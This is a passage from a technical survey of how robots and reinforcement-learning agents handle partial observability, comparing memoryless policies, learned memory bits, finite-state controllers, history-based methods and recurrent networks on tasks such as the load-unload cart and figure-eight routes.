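- In Chrisman's shuttle problem, a spacecraft carries supplies between two stations and has to back into each dock.

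| Task and measure | Sarsa with traces, no memory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's grid, total steps from 46 starting squares | 416 | 404 if the robot could see its state |
| Office, goal reached within 251 steps | 77% | 58.6% for the best earlier method with memory |
| Parr and Russell's grid, reward per step | 0.024 | 0.12 with memory |
| Shuttle, reward per step | 1.02 | 1.81 with memory |

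The best deterministic memoryless policy for Sutton's grid takes 416 steps, as Littman had found by a search that needed much more computation. Loch and Singh confirmed the optimum for the small grid by testing all 4,096 policies, and for the shuttle by testing all 243. The office result shows that the earlier belief-based methods were poor approximations, because an ideal controller with memory could always ignore its memory and so could not have done worse than Sarsa.

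In *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*, Loch cut the eligibility traces off after two steps and still obtained the same results on all four tasks. With one-step learning, the robot reached the goal in only 51% of the office trials, and the shuttle never reached its goal. One-step learning worked well only on Parr and Russell's grid.

The method is less reliable than these results suggest. When Crook and Hayes ran Sarsa with traces 100 times on Sutton's grid, 80 runs ended with the best memoryless policy and 20 with a policy that failed from at least one starting square. One-step Sarsa never found the best memoryless policy, although 64 of its runs produced a policy that reached the goal from every starting square.

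They also repeated the corridor experiment. One-step learning, which Whitehead had thought could not find the right policy, found it in just over 65% of runs if the robot gradually stopped exploring. If the robot kept taking a random action 1% of the time, its policy continued to oscillate. With traces, every run found the right policy almost at once.

In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) measured the two kinds of loss separately in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The controller has to keep a visible quantity near zero while a hidden one disturbs it. The best memoryless policy in the class the learner searches incurs a 10.4% higher penalty than an ideal controller. On average, one-step learning moves the controller away from that policy and settles only at one whose penalty is a further 35% higher. The learner could represent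 the correct values but misestimated the effect of the hidden quantity. Making it look further ahead before relying on its own estimates removed the problem, but adding a memory of past observations did not.

### Learning the odds of each action

Sarsa and Q-learning normally end with one action per reading, but the best memoryless policy may need to randomise. It is also unclear what "best" means. Singh and colleagues give an example in which a robot can reach the same aliased reading from two places. Action A earns 100 if the robot came from one place and loses 100 if it came from the other, and action B does the opposite. Changing the probability of choosing A therefore improves the result for one starting place and worsens it for the other. For this reason, they recommend judging a policy by its long-run average reward per step.

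In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan designed a method for this measure. For each reading and action, the program records how far the rewards that follow exceed the long-run average. It then slightly raises the probability of the actions that did better than the others for that reading. Because it adds up real rewards instead of relying on the stored value of the next reading, it avoids the averaging error of one-step learning. If the estimates are accurate, each small change improves the policy until no small change can, though a quite different policy might still be better.

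Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a version of this method in 1998. On Parr and Russell's grid, it earned a reward of 0.047 per step, about twice the best deterministic result but well below the 0.12 possible with memory. Three squares in that grid share a reading, and one of them is beside the penalty square. A deterministic robot has to move north in all three to stay safe, so it can get stuck against a wall until it happens to slip sideways.

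Randomising helped more in a task where a program assigns jobs to three servers, each fastest at one type of job. The program's input includes the type of the new job but not how busy the servers are. Always choosing the fastest server for the job placed 87% of jobs, and the rest arrived when that server was full. The learned policy sent some jobs to other servers at random and placed 95%.

### Why strict alternation remains out of reach

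Memoryless learning is useful when one action, or one fixed set of action probabilities, works nearly as well as the best action in every state that produces the same reading. In Sutton's grid, for example, the aliased squares add only 12 steps in total over all 46 starts. But in the shuttle problem, the learner found the best memoryless policy and still earned little more than half the reward possible with memory.

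Policies that act on the current reading alone do even worse when the task requires strict alternation. Williams and Singh also ran their method on the two-state example, where it learned to choose each action about half the time, which is far worse than alternating. Eligibility traces record the robot's latest actions, but the program uses them only to correct its values, not to choose the next action. A policy that could read the trace could alternate, but it would then be using the trace as internal memory.

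Adding past readings to the current one is another form of memory. In Loch and Singh's experiments, adding one previous reading raised the reward on Parr and Russell's grid from 0.024 to 0.112, and adding two raised the reward on the shuttle from 1.02 to 1.80. Past readings would not help in the two-state example, because both states give the same reading. On the figure eight, the stored readings would have to go back through the whole shared corridor to the loop before it. Peshkin and colleagues instead gave Sarsa a few memory bits and let it learn when to change them.

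## A cart that cannot sense whether it is loaded

The main test for these memory bits was the load-unload problem. In the version that Peshkin and colleagues studied most closely, a cart drives along a track with five stations. It starts at the unloading point at the left end, picks up a load at the loading point at the right end, and earns a reward when it returns to the left end. Its sensors can identify each end, but they give the same reading at all three stations in between and cannot detect the load. At each middle station, the cart has to go right if it is empty and left if it is loaded.

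### A controller with two memory states

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) defines it by its set of memory states, the state in which it starts, and two rules. For each combination of memory state and reading, one rule gives the action and the other gives the next memory state.

The cart needs two memory states, "outbound" and "returning". Each cell of the table gives the next move, followed by the next memory state.

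| Memory state | At the unloading point | At a middle station | At the loading point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound (start) | right, outbound | right, outbound | left, returning |
| Returning | right, outbound | left, returning | left, returning |

The two rows are the same at the ends of the track because the reading alone determines what the cart does there. The memory state affects the move only at the middle stations. The memory state changes only at the ends, so the same table works for a track of any length.

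The cart could instead store its last move and repeat it at every middle station. This also takes one bit, but it handles mistakes less well. Learning programs sometimes make a random move to explore. If that move is in the wrong direction, a cart that repeats its last move will continue that way until it reaches an end, while a cart that uses the table above will turn round at the next station.

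### What one bit saves

Under a deterministic memoryless policy, the cart never completes a trip. If it always goes right at the middle stations, it reaches the loading point and then moves back and forth forever between that point and the neighbouring station. If it always goes left, it never gets past the first middle station.

A cart that chooses at random does complete its trips, but slowly. Suppose the two ends are n moves apart, and the cart turns round at the ends and tosses a fair coin at every middle station. Let h(k) be the average number of moves it still needs to reach the loading point when it is k moves from the unloading point. Then h(n) = 0 and h(0) = 1 + h(1), and at the middle stations

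h(k) = 1 + ½ h(k − 1) + ½ h(k + 1)

Let d(k) = h(k) − h(k + 1), the average number of moves the cart takes to get from station k to the next station on the right. The equation for h(0) gives d(0) = 1, and rearranging the other equation gives d(k) = d(k − 1) + 2. The trips between successive stations therefore take 1, 3, 5, … moves on average. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so the cart takes an average of n² moves to get from station 0 to station n. The return journey is a mirror image and takes another n² moves on average.

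A round trip therefore takes 2n² moves on average, compared with 2n for a cart with one bit. With five stations (n = 4), that is 32 moves instead of 8. With eight stations (n = 7), it is 98 instead of 14.

A biased coin makes the round trip longer on average. If the cart goes right with probability 0.6 on the five-station track, the outward journey shortens from 16 moves to about 10, but the return journey lengthens from 16 to about 29. If ρ is the probability of going left divided by the probability of going right, the average outward journey is a sum of powers of ρ with positive coefficients, and the average return journey is the same sum with 1/ρ in place of ρ. Since ρʲ + 1/ρʲ is smallest when ρ = 1, the fair coin is the best memoryless policy.

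### Learning when to change the bit

Peshkin and colleagues had the cart learn the table rather than supplying it. They added the memory bit to the cart's sensor readings, added actions that change the bit, and then used ordinary methods for learning a memoryless policy. The learning program therefore treats the bit as external memory, even though the controller stores it.

Learning proceeds as follows:

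1. The program receives the sensor reading together with the current value of the bit. Three readings and two values make six combinations.
2. It chooses one of four actions: go left, go right, set the bit or clear it. A table holds a value for each action in each combination, and actions with higher values are more likely.
3. A move changes the cart's position and leaves the bit as it was, while a memory action changes only the bit.
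4. When the trial ends, the program uses the reward to correct the values in the table.

The bit has no meaning at the start. The program has to learn both when to change it and how to act on it.

In this design, changing the bit takes a time step. The best trial on the five-station track takes nine steps, which matches eight moves plus one change of the bit. The alternative is to pair each move with a new memory value in a single action, so that changing memory takes no extra step, but the number of actions then grows quickly as bits are added. With five bits, the cart would have 64 paired actions, compared with 12 actions if each bit had its own "set" and "clear".

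The experiments compared two learning methods. One was Sarsa with eligibility traces and λ = 1, which adjusts every choice made during a trial towards the total reward that followed it. The other was VAPS (value and policy search), a method by Baird and Moore that can mix the correction of stored values with a direct search for better action probabilities. Peshkin and colleagues used only the direct search, known as VAPS(1). It chooses action u for combined reading x with a probability proportional to e^(Q(x, u)/c), where Q(x, u) is the value in the table and c sets how random the choice is. After a trial, it changes each value in proportion to the reward and to

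T(x, u) = [ N(x, u) − E(x, u) ] / c

N(x, u) is the number of times the program took action u for x during the trial, and E(x, u) is the number expected from its probabilities. A bad result therefore counts most against actions the program took more often than expected.

Sarsa and VAPS each had 50 runs of 1,000 trials on the five-station track, and they did about equally well. Most runs settled on the nine-step solution, though a few found it and then lost it. Sarsa worked best with λ = 1, and VAPS needed to rely almost entirely on direct search. Both settings avoid the error that one-step learning made in the corridor.

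Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point, where picking up a load brought a penalty. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa did not. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes takes the wrong load while exploring. Sarsa then lowers the values of all the choices on that trip, including the correct ones, while VAPS(1) mainly lowers the value of the unusual choice that caused the penalty. The researchers designed the task to bring out this difference, so the results do not show how often Sarsa would fail on other tasks.

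### Memory bits as controller states

A memoryless policy for the cart with a bit takes a reading and a bit value, and gives a move and a new bit value. If we call the bit values "memory states", this is the pair of rules that defines a finite-state controller. With L bits, the controller has 2ᴸ memory states. A designer can also turn any finite-state controller into bits by numbering its memory states in binary. The match is exact when the cart can move and change its memory in the same step.

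*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses the same idea to simplify planning. It makes one copy of the problem for each memory state and labels every reading with the copy it comes from. A memoryless policy for the enlarged problem is then a finite-state controller for the original one. The cart has eight hidden states, since it can be at each of the three middle stations with or without a load. With two memory states, the enlarged problem has 16 hidden states and six readings.

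Results about memoryless policies therefore carry over to controllers with memory. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) showed that the hidden state and the memory state together form a Markov chain, so a program that knows the model can compute the value of any given controller by solving a set of linear equations. Finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding the best memoryless policy for the enlarged problem.

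In a companion paper from the same year, *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues extended VAPS to learn the controller's memory changes directly. They noted that the learning steps are the same whether the memory is treated as external bits or as internal states.

The choice of description affects the size of the search. Both papers use controllers in which each memory state has one fixed action and the reading determines only the next memory state. The cart needs only two such states, one for going right and one for going left. But a design with one external bit becomes six states, one for each combination of bit value and reading. This larger controller has fewer free choices per state because the bit design fixes part of its structure in advance. Whether this makes the search easier depends on how well that structure suits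 the task.

Unlike a stored bit, a physical mark can be read only when the robot's sensors can reach it. The sensors can always reach a mark that is part of the robot's own body, such as a closed gripper.

### Why useful memory is hard to learn

Later researchers had mixed results with memory bits. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier attempts to use binary memory had done poorly in practice. On several standard test problems, other forms of external memory did better than binary memory and a common type of recurrent network.

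Part of the difficulty is that a bit is useful only if the robot both changes it at the right moments and responds to it correctly. Learning when to change the bit doesn't help if the cart behaves the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, nor does responding to a bit that changes at random.

Aberdeen and Baxter stated this as a theorem in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2002). Their programs improve a controller by making small changes to its probabilities in whatever direction increases the reward. If all memory states start with the same action probabilities and the same probabilities for the next memory state, a small change to the memory rules has no effect on the reward, so the program has no indication of which way to change them. Starting with small random differences gives it only a very weak indication.

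They solved this by allowing each memory state to lead to only a few others, picked at random at the start. Different sequences of readings then tend to put the controller in different memory states even before it has learned anything. They tested this on a task in which an agent must visit a signpost, remember which way it points, and turn that way at a later junction. With 20 memory states, all runs failed when every state could lead to every other. When each could lead to only three, a program that knew the model succeeded in all ten runs, and one that learned from experience alone succeeded in eight of ten.

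*Learning What to Memorize* (2021) took another approach to the load-unload problem, giving the program an extra reward for keeping rare readings in memory. The rarest readings come from the two ends of the track, and these are also the ones worth remembering. This program learned faster than VAPS(1) with one bit and changed its memory less often. A program that always stored only the previous reading did worse than both, because at most middle stations the previous reading came from another middle station. The extra reward suits this task well, but in other tasks a rare reading may be irrelevant.

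### Keeping the history itself

A robot can avoid having to decide in advance what to remember by recording everything and working out later which parts matter. In the mid-1990s, McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called Nearest Sequence Memory. After each step, the program adds the action, reading and reward to one long chain of records. To judge its present situation, it looks for earlier moments with a similar recent past. It measures the similarity of moments i and j by counting back from each until the records differ:

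n(i, j) = 1 + n(i − 1, j − 1) if the records at i − 1 and j − 1 are identical, and 0 otherwise

For each possible action, the program looks at the earlier moments when it took that action and picks the k whose histories match its current history furthest back. It averages their stored estimates of future reward and normally takes the action with the highest average. It then updates the estimates that contributed to that choice.

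Suppose the cart on the load-unload track has moved left twice since leaving the loading point. Some earlier moments match only its last move, and the cart may have been empty in a few of them because it sometimes moves left while exploring. In every moment that matches all the way back to the loading point, the cart was loaded. These matches are the longest, so the program selects them over the others once it has recorded enough of them.

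McCallum compared this method with three others, using tasks that their own designers had chosen:

| Task | Nearest Sequence Memory | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Docking a spacecraft, with some sensors wrong 30% of the time | under 1,000 steps | almost 8,000 steps |
| Two mazes in which the robot senses only adjacent walls | about a twentieth of the steps | solved both |
| Two further mazes of the same kind | solved both | solved neither |
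| Fetching two cups, with no reward until the end | about 15 trials | about 100 trials |

The method kept only the latest 1,000 records in each task. It learned quickly because it never had to discard experience when its representation of the task changed. But its policies were not always optimal, and the one for docking fell slightly short. McCallum thought this was mainly because the method treats every difference between two histories as important, even those that are only noise.

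His later methods addressed this with a statistical test. He had already used one in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, whose method divides a memory state in two only if doing so helps to predict future reward. U-Tree, which McCallum describes in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, combines such a test with the chain of records. It starts with a single memory state and tries possible distinctions, such as the colour of a truck now or the action two steps ago. If the rewards that follow differ by more than chance would explain, the program keeps the distinction and divides the state.

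McCallum tested U-Tree in a simulated driving task. A car had to weave through slower and faster trucks on a four-lane road, and it could look in only one direction at a time. The sensors could give more than 2,500 different readings, and in some situations the right action depended on three steps of memory. A table covering every sequence of three readings would have needed about 16 billion entries. U-Tree used 143 memory states and drove better than a policy that an expert wrote in two hours.

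Methods that search recent history work only if they reach back to the event that matters, which here is the cart's last visit to an end of the track. On a long track, a cart that often moves the wrong way may take hundreds of steps between the two ends, and the chain of matching steps may not extend back to that visit. A memory bit that changes only at the ends keeps the right value however long the trip takes.

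### How much memory is enough

For a simple task, a designer can work out how many memory states the robot needs by grouping histories that require the same future behaviour for any later sensor readings. At the middle stations there are two such groups, one for an empty cart and one for a loaded cart. Histories with the same next action can still belong in different groups. In the bowl-lifting task, the next action is the same after two lifts as after three, but later actions differ.

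*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) gives a general measure of the value lost to limited memory. Let D(B) be the difference between the value of the best policy that uses the full history and the value of the best controller with B bits of memory, or at most 2ᴮ memory states. If D(B) is zero, B bits are enough. In the earlier two-state example, D(0) is 9 and D(1) is 0. One bit is also enough on the load-unload track. In harder tasks, D(B) may shrink with each added bit without ever reaching zero, and the designer has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

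*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient memory is undecidable, meaning no general procedure can do it, even though a controller's performance can depend heavily on its memory size. Designers therefore estimate the size or try several. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) looks for one controller that works across a family of related problems. To set the memory size, it briefly runs an existing planner on a sample of those problems. The planner's results indicate how many memory states to allow for each reading, and the method uses the largest number from the sample.

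Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues tested controllers with different numbers of memory states on a cart that had to balance a pole. When they hid the speeds of the cart and the pole, the memoryless methods failed, and controllers with two, three, four and ten states did better the more states they had. The researchers stopped after 500,000 trials, while performance was still rising, so the experiment did not show how many states would be enough. When the speeds were visible, memory was unnecessary, and the two-state controller learned more slowly than a memoryless one because it had more possibilities to search.

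Aberdeen and Baxter found that the benefit of adding memory can level off early. In their simulated corridors, 12% of a robot's actions failed and 12% of its sensor readings were wrong. A memoryless robot that learned from experience earned an average reward of 1.35 per 100 steps. With five memory states it earned 2.06, with ten 2.18, and with 20 about 2.1. A robot that received the full belief, computed from a correct model, averaged 2.67. The levelling off was partly due to the training, because the larger controllers got no more experience than the smaller ones. When a program used the model to calculate improvements exactly, a controller with 20 memory states averaged 2.89, more than the robot that learned to act on the full belief.

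## Mobile robots that keep their place in a recurrent network

A recurrent network uses its past activity as memory. Unlike a finite-state controller, it has no fixed list of memory states, and training determines what the activity represents. The figure-eight robot of 2022 used this kind of memory to alternate its turns, and researchers had been using it on robots since the mid-1990s.

### How feedback becomes memory

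A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. In a feedforward network, activity runs only from the sensors towards the motors, so once training has fixed the weights, the network is a memoryless policy. A recurrent network has at least one loop in its connections. As Jaeger explains, activity can persist in such a loop even without input, which gives the network a memory.

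In the common form, a group of hidden units sits between the sensors and the motors, and the units also feed into one another:

h(t) = f( W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b )

Here x(t) is the sensor reading at time step t, and h(t) lists the activities of the hidden units. W holds the weights from the sensors, U holds the weights between the hidden units, and b holds a constant for each unit. The function f keeps every activity within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. The network computes its action from h(t). If U is zero, h(t) depends only on the current reading. Otherwise it also depends on h(t − 1), and through h(t − 1) on all the earlier readings.

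In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme note that researchers usually regard the weights of a recurrent network as its long-term memory, because only training changes them. The activity the network feeds back can change from moment to moment and serves as short-term memory.

Two units are enough for the figure eight. Let the signal j be 1 for a single time step when the robot reaches the crossing, and 0 at all other times. Unit m records that the last turn was to the left, and unit r is active when the robot should turn right:

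m(t) = 1 if m(t − 1) − r(t − 1) + j(t) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

r(t) = 1 if m(t − 1) + j(t) > 1.5, and 0 otherwise

Both units start at 0. At the crossing, the robot turns right if r is 1 and left if r is 0.

| Moment | j | m | r | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| On the left loop | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Second visit | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| On the right loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

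m stays at 1 throughout the left loop because its previous value is enough to keep it above its threshold. On the second visit, m and the crossing signal together activate r. One step later, r switches m off, so the third visit repeats the first.

A single unit of this kind could not do this, because the crossing signal always adds the same amount to its total. The signal can switch the unit on or switch it off, but it can't do each in turn. The example also works only if the signal lasts exactly one step. If it lasted two steps on the first visit, r would become active on the second step and the robot would start turning right. A real robot senses a junction for many steps, so its network must also distinguish arriving at a place from still being there.

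### A toy car that approached and left a light

The weights in this example are set by hand. In *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, Meeden (1996) used training to find the weights for a modified toy car. The car drove in a box measuring 1.2 by 0.6 metres, with a light in one corner. It had to approach the light until the sum of its two light readings rose above 1.7, then move or turn away until the sum fell below 0.6, and then repeat the cycle. It also had to keep moving and avoid the walls. Between the two limits, the same light reading could require the car to approach or to leave.

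The car had four touch sensors and two light sensors, and its network had five hidden units that fed back into one another. Each action lasted one second and moved the car 11 to 18 centimetres. Its turning circle was too wide for the box, so it often had to reverse. In one version of the task, an extra input gave the current goal, +1 for approaching and −1 for leaving. In the other, this input was always 0, so the network had to keep track of the goal on its own.

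Meeden compared two training methods. The first was a form of back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to find how to change each weight. The network's outputs set the probabilities of switching each motor on or off and of running it in either direction. When an action was rewarded, the program made it more likely in similar circumstances. When an action was punished, the program made the opposite settings more likely, but with a smaller correction because they were only a guess at a better action.

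The second method was a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 networks. Each network drove the car for 120 actions and received a single score. The program then repeatedly picked two networks and replaced the lower-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other.

Meeden ran each method ten times on each version of the task. The tests measured how many of 300 actions broke one of the rules, and the average number of steps the car needed to reach its goal from 70 starting situations. If the car had not arrived after 50 steps, the attempt was counted as 51 steps.

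| Network | Actions punished | Average steps to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with goal input | 93% | 43.1 |
| Back-propagation, with goal input | 24% | 13.4 |
| Genetic algorithm, with goal input | 33% | 13.6 |
| Back-propagation, without goal input | 49% | 27.0 |
| Genetic algorithm, without goal input | 46% | 24.7 |

Networks trained without the goal input did much better than untrained ones but took about twice as long to reach each goal as networks that received it. Only one of the 20 runs without the goal input met Meeden's standard of having at most 35% of actions punished during training, compared with 15 of the 20 runs with it.

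The missing information was only one bit, and a single unit with feedback could have stored it. If L(t) is the sum of the light readings, the unit is

m(t) = 1 if L(t) + 1.1 m(t − 1) > 1.7, and 0 otherwise

This unit switches on when L rises above 1.7 and stays on until L falls to 0.6, so on (1) means "leave" and off (0) means "approach". Like a thermostat, it has separate limits for switching on and off. Five hidden units were enough to implement something like this, so the difficulty must have been mainly in learning it.

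In three of the ten networks that Meeden trained with back-propagation, one hidden unit stayed near its maximum most of the time and dropped sharply for a few steps just as the car completed an approach. These three networks needed about 20 steps to reach a goal, compared with 30 for the other seven. In the network that Meeden plotted, the unit also dropped a few times when no approach had ended. Ziemke and Sharkey later described the network as having formed an internal representation of its current goal, but the plot supports only the narrower claim that the unit marked the moment when the goal changed. The unit had the same high value during most of both phases, so its value alone can't have indicated which phase the network was in.

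The networks from the genetic algorithm may have needed even less memory of the goal. During both phases, most of them alternated between reversing to the right and driving forward to the left. Both moves turn the front of the car the same way, so a car that keeps alternating will face the light at some point and face away from it later, whatever its goal. A network may need some memory to alternate the moves, but it could do so without storing the goal.

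Meeden ran these comparisons in a simulator based on measurements of the real car. In other tests, Meeden moved trained networks from the simulator to the car, where they performed better than in simulation. Meeden attributed this to the noise that the simulator added to every movement, which exposed the networks to a wider range of situations during training.

In a follow-up experiment, Meeden saved a successful network's hidden activity each time it reached a goal, together with the five sensor readings that came before. A new network then received the saved activity that best fitted its current reading, in place of a goal input. It learned faster than the original networks, which had been given the goal. Meeden took this to mean that the saved activity held information about when to change from one pattern of movement to another.

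### Identical objects in two zones

Meeden's car had to infer from its light readings when the goal had changed, but the robot in an experiment Ziemke published in 1999 received a distinct signal of the change. It was a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot common in research at the time, with infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects. It had to hit the objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, it could sense the boundary line only while passing over it, so nothing in its readings distinguished an object inside the circle from one outside.

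If the robot starts outside the circle, unit m of the two-unit network could track the zone by switching at the boundary line instead of at the crossing. It would be 1 inside and 0 outside. But it could not correct its own errors. If the robot touched the line and turned back, the unit would switch even though the robot was still in the same zone, and the robot would treat every object wrongly until another such error cancelled the first.

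Ziemke trained ordinary recurrent networks on the task, and they solved it. Ziemke and Thieme report that these networks kept track of the zone by feeding back several different patterns of activity rather than a single on-off value like m, so an observer would have to find out which patterns went with which zone. Ziemke also tried networks that store the zone by changing their connection weights while the robot drives.

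### A real robot that found its way back to its route

Tani and Fukumura faced the problem of lost memory in 1995. Their paper, *A Dynamical Systems Approach for a Learnable Autonomous Robot*, described a real robot called Yamabico that learned to alternate endlessly between driving a figure of eight and a single loop. Both routes began at the same branching point, where the robot had to choose the one it had not just finished.

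A laser range finder measured the distance to the nearest surface in 24 directions across a 160-degree arc in front of the robot. A fixed program steered towards the most open direction. Whenever a second opening appeared, marking a branching point, the recurrent network determined whether the robot kept to the current opening or switched to the new one. The network therefore did not have to learn steering or obstacle avoidance.

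A separate network compressed the 24 distances into three numbers. The recurrent network received these three numbers and the values of two context units, which it had computed at the previous branching point. Its remaining parts were eight hidden units and one output for the decision (Tani, 1995, *Dynamical Systems Approach in Learnable Autonomous Robots*).

A trainer led the robot to the route from ten starting places and supplied the right choice at every branching point. The researchers then adjusted the weights by back-propagation through time. This method treats the successive steps of a recurrent network as the layers of one long feedforward network, so it can calculate how a weight used at an early step contributed to a later error.

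The researchers tested the robot from arbitrary starting positions, with random values in the context units. At first it often chose wrongly, because these values were unrelated to its position. After some wandering, it always settled into the route. Noise in the sensors or motors sometimes pushed it off the route, and each time it returned after a while.

To see how the network kept its place, Tani and Fukumura recorded its inputs and context units over four rounds of the route. At the shared branching point, the three inputs varied considerably between visits, but the variation was unrelated to which part of the route came next. The two context units had clearly different values depending on which part came next. The number of branching points the robot detected also varied between rounds, so a network that merely counted them would have lost its place.

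The robot could recover because other parts of the route gave distinctive sequences of readings. As it passed through a familiar sequence, the readings gradually moved the context units to the right values for that part of the route, whatever their starting values. In dynamical systems terms, the route had become an attractor, a pattern of behaviour to which the robot and its network return from many starting conditions. The two-unit network has no such attractor because it receives the same signal on every visit.

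*Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (Tani, 1996) presents this ability to recover as a main argument for recurrent networks over programs that follow a graph of landmarks. If such a program misreads a landmark, it may find no valid next state and halt. A designer can prevent this by specifying a next state for every possible reading, as in the finite-state controller for the load-unload cart. But a misread landmark can still put that controller in the wrong state, and whether it recovers depends on the designer's rules.

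Tani also used an obstacle to test how another recurrent network on the same robot recovered from errors. This network had four context units and predicted the next sensor reading instead of choosing the route. Its predictions went wrong after the second branching point, when the robot met the obstacle, which had not been there during training. Someone removed the obstacle while the robot kept driving, and the predictions were right again after the sixth branching point.

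In more rugged surroundings, the robot often failed to detect branching points and could not always keep to the route. Tani and Fukumura give example runs rather than a success rate, so it is hard to say how often or how quickly the robot recovered.

### Four paths from one junction

In the tasks described so far, the robot had to keep track of two alternatives. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot a task that required it to remember more. They modelled the task on an experiment with rats in a triple T-maze. The robot left home along a single corridor, turned left or right at each of two junctions, reached one of four rewards, and then returned home. Each reward counted only once per trial, so on each trip the robot had to take a path it had not yet taken. It could not see the rewards, and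 doors closed behind it so that it could not turn back.

The robot had eight proximity sensors, an accelerometer and a camera with only 80 grey pixels. Together these gave 91 inputs, which fed 50 recurrent units, and the units set the speeds of the two wheels. A separate built-in rule steered the robot away from walls when it came very close. At each step, a unit's new activity was

Rᵢ(t) = 0.99 tanh( sᵢ(t) ) + 0.01 Rᵢ(t − 1)

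where sᵢ(t) is the weighted sum of the current inputs and of the other 49 units' previous activities, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A unit carries over only 1% of its own previous activity directly, so information that is to last has to circulate among the units.

An evolutionary algorithm set all 7,150 weights. It tested 50 candidates in each of 200 generations and averaged each candidate's score over five trials. The score was the number of different rewards found, plus the fraction of visits after which the robot got home, minus 0.2 for each repeated path. The highest possible score was 5. The researchers ran the algorithm five times and kept the best network from each run.

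During evolution, the best scores came close to 5. When the researchers retested the five winning networks in 20 trials each, the average score was 3.65. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since the highest of many five-trial averages is likely to be above that network's true average.

An average of 3.65 is also about what a robot could get without memory. In the later generations, the best candidates finished in under 3,500 of the 5,000 steps allowed, or less than 875 steps per trip, so a trial had time for about five trips. In five trips, a robot that chose among the four paths at random would on average find three different rewards and repeat a path nearly twice. If it always got home, it would score about 3.7, compared with about 3.5 for four trips and 3.8 for six. A perfect trial doesn't prove that a robot used memory either, because random choice would find all four rewards in the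 first four trips about 9% of the time.

There is better evidence that the choices were not random. Each of the five networks had its own pattern of choices, and three of them tended to take path 1 after path 4. That tendency requires some trace of the last trip. The trace could be in the network's activity, but it could also be in the robot's position or heading when it arrived home, because it returned from different sides of the maze.

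Zou and colleagues then tested what they could predict from the 50 activities. In the corridor before the first junction, they correctly predicted which of the four paths the robot was about to take in 41% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Before the second junction, they correctly predicted the next turn in 77% of cases on one side of the maze and 69% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. On the way home, they identified which of two rewards the robot had just visited in only 47% and 55% of cases, no better than guessing.

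The researchers concluded that the network must still have held information about past paths, because the robot avoided repeating them. The comparison with random choice makes this conclusion doubtful. However, their failure to read the past path from the network's activity does not show that the information was absent, because their method compared average patterns of activity at each place and could have missed information stored in another form.

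They also shuffled parts of the system at every time step. Shuffling any one kind of sensor input had no significant effect. Shuffling the recurrent weights lowered the score from 3.65 to 2.95, which they took as a sign that the activity circulating in the network was essential. But shuffling the input or output weights lowered it about as much. Any of these changes could also spoil the robot's steering, so a lower score does not show that the robot lost a memory.

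### Why long delays are hard to learn

The two-unit network can hold its bit for any length of time, but a network that learns from examples may not find weights that do this. Sutskever and Hinton (2009), in *Temporal Kernel Recurrent Neural Networks*, write that hidden units can "in principle" store information and use it many time steps later. In back-propagation through time, the correction for an early step passes back through every step in between, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the correction is left after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the correction grows almost 14,000-fold and can undo what the network has already learned.

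Tani and Fukumura's design reduced this problem. The range finder produced a new image every 150 milliseconds, but the recurrent network ran only at branching points, so a long drive between two decisions was a single step for the network. This worked because the fixed program could handle the driving between branching points. A network that controls the wheels directly, like those of Meeden and of Zou and colleagues, has to preserve its memory through every movement.

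Evolution avoids the shrinking corrections because it doesn't calculate any. It needs only a score for each network, but the score doesn't show which weights caused a failure, so evolution needs far more trials. Meeden's genetic algorithm could use up to 15 million actions in one run, against at most 750,000 for back-propagation. At one second per action, the real car would have had to drive nonstop for about 174 days with the genetic algorithm and nearly nine with back-propagation. Meeden therefore trained in simulation, where 5,000 actions took less than a minute. Much larger networks have since used learned memory, including the vision-language-action models that controlled robot arms in 2026.

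## A trash-collecting robot whose modules compete for control

Evolution can also produce a robot that responds to the same scene in two ways without any memory in its network. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a Khepera robot that had to clear trash from a walled arena. The arena measured 60 by 35 centimetres and contained five paper-covered cylinders in random places. The robot had to find a cylinder, lift it with a gripper, carry it to a wall and drop it on the other side. This meant approaching cylinders and avoiding walls when its gripper was empty, but approaching walls and avoiding the other cylinders when it was carrying one.

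Six infrared sensors at the front of the robot detected surfaces up to about 4 centimetres away. A seventh sensor, a light beam across the gripper, showed whether the robot was holding something. A cylinder straight ahead gave the same infrared readings whether the gripper was full or empty, so only the gripper sensor distinguished a cylinder to pick up from one to avoid.

### Two modules for each output

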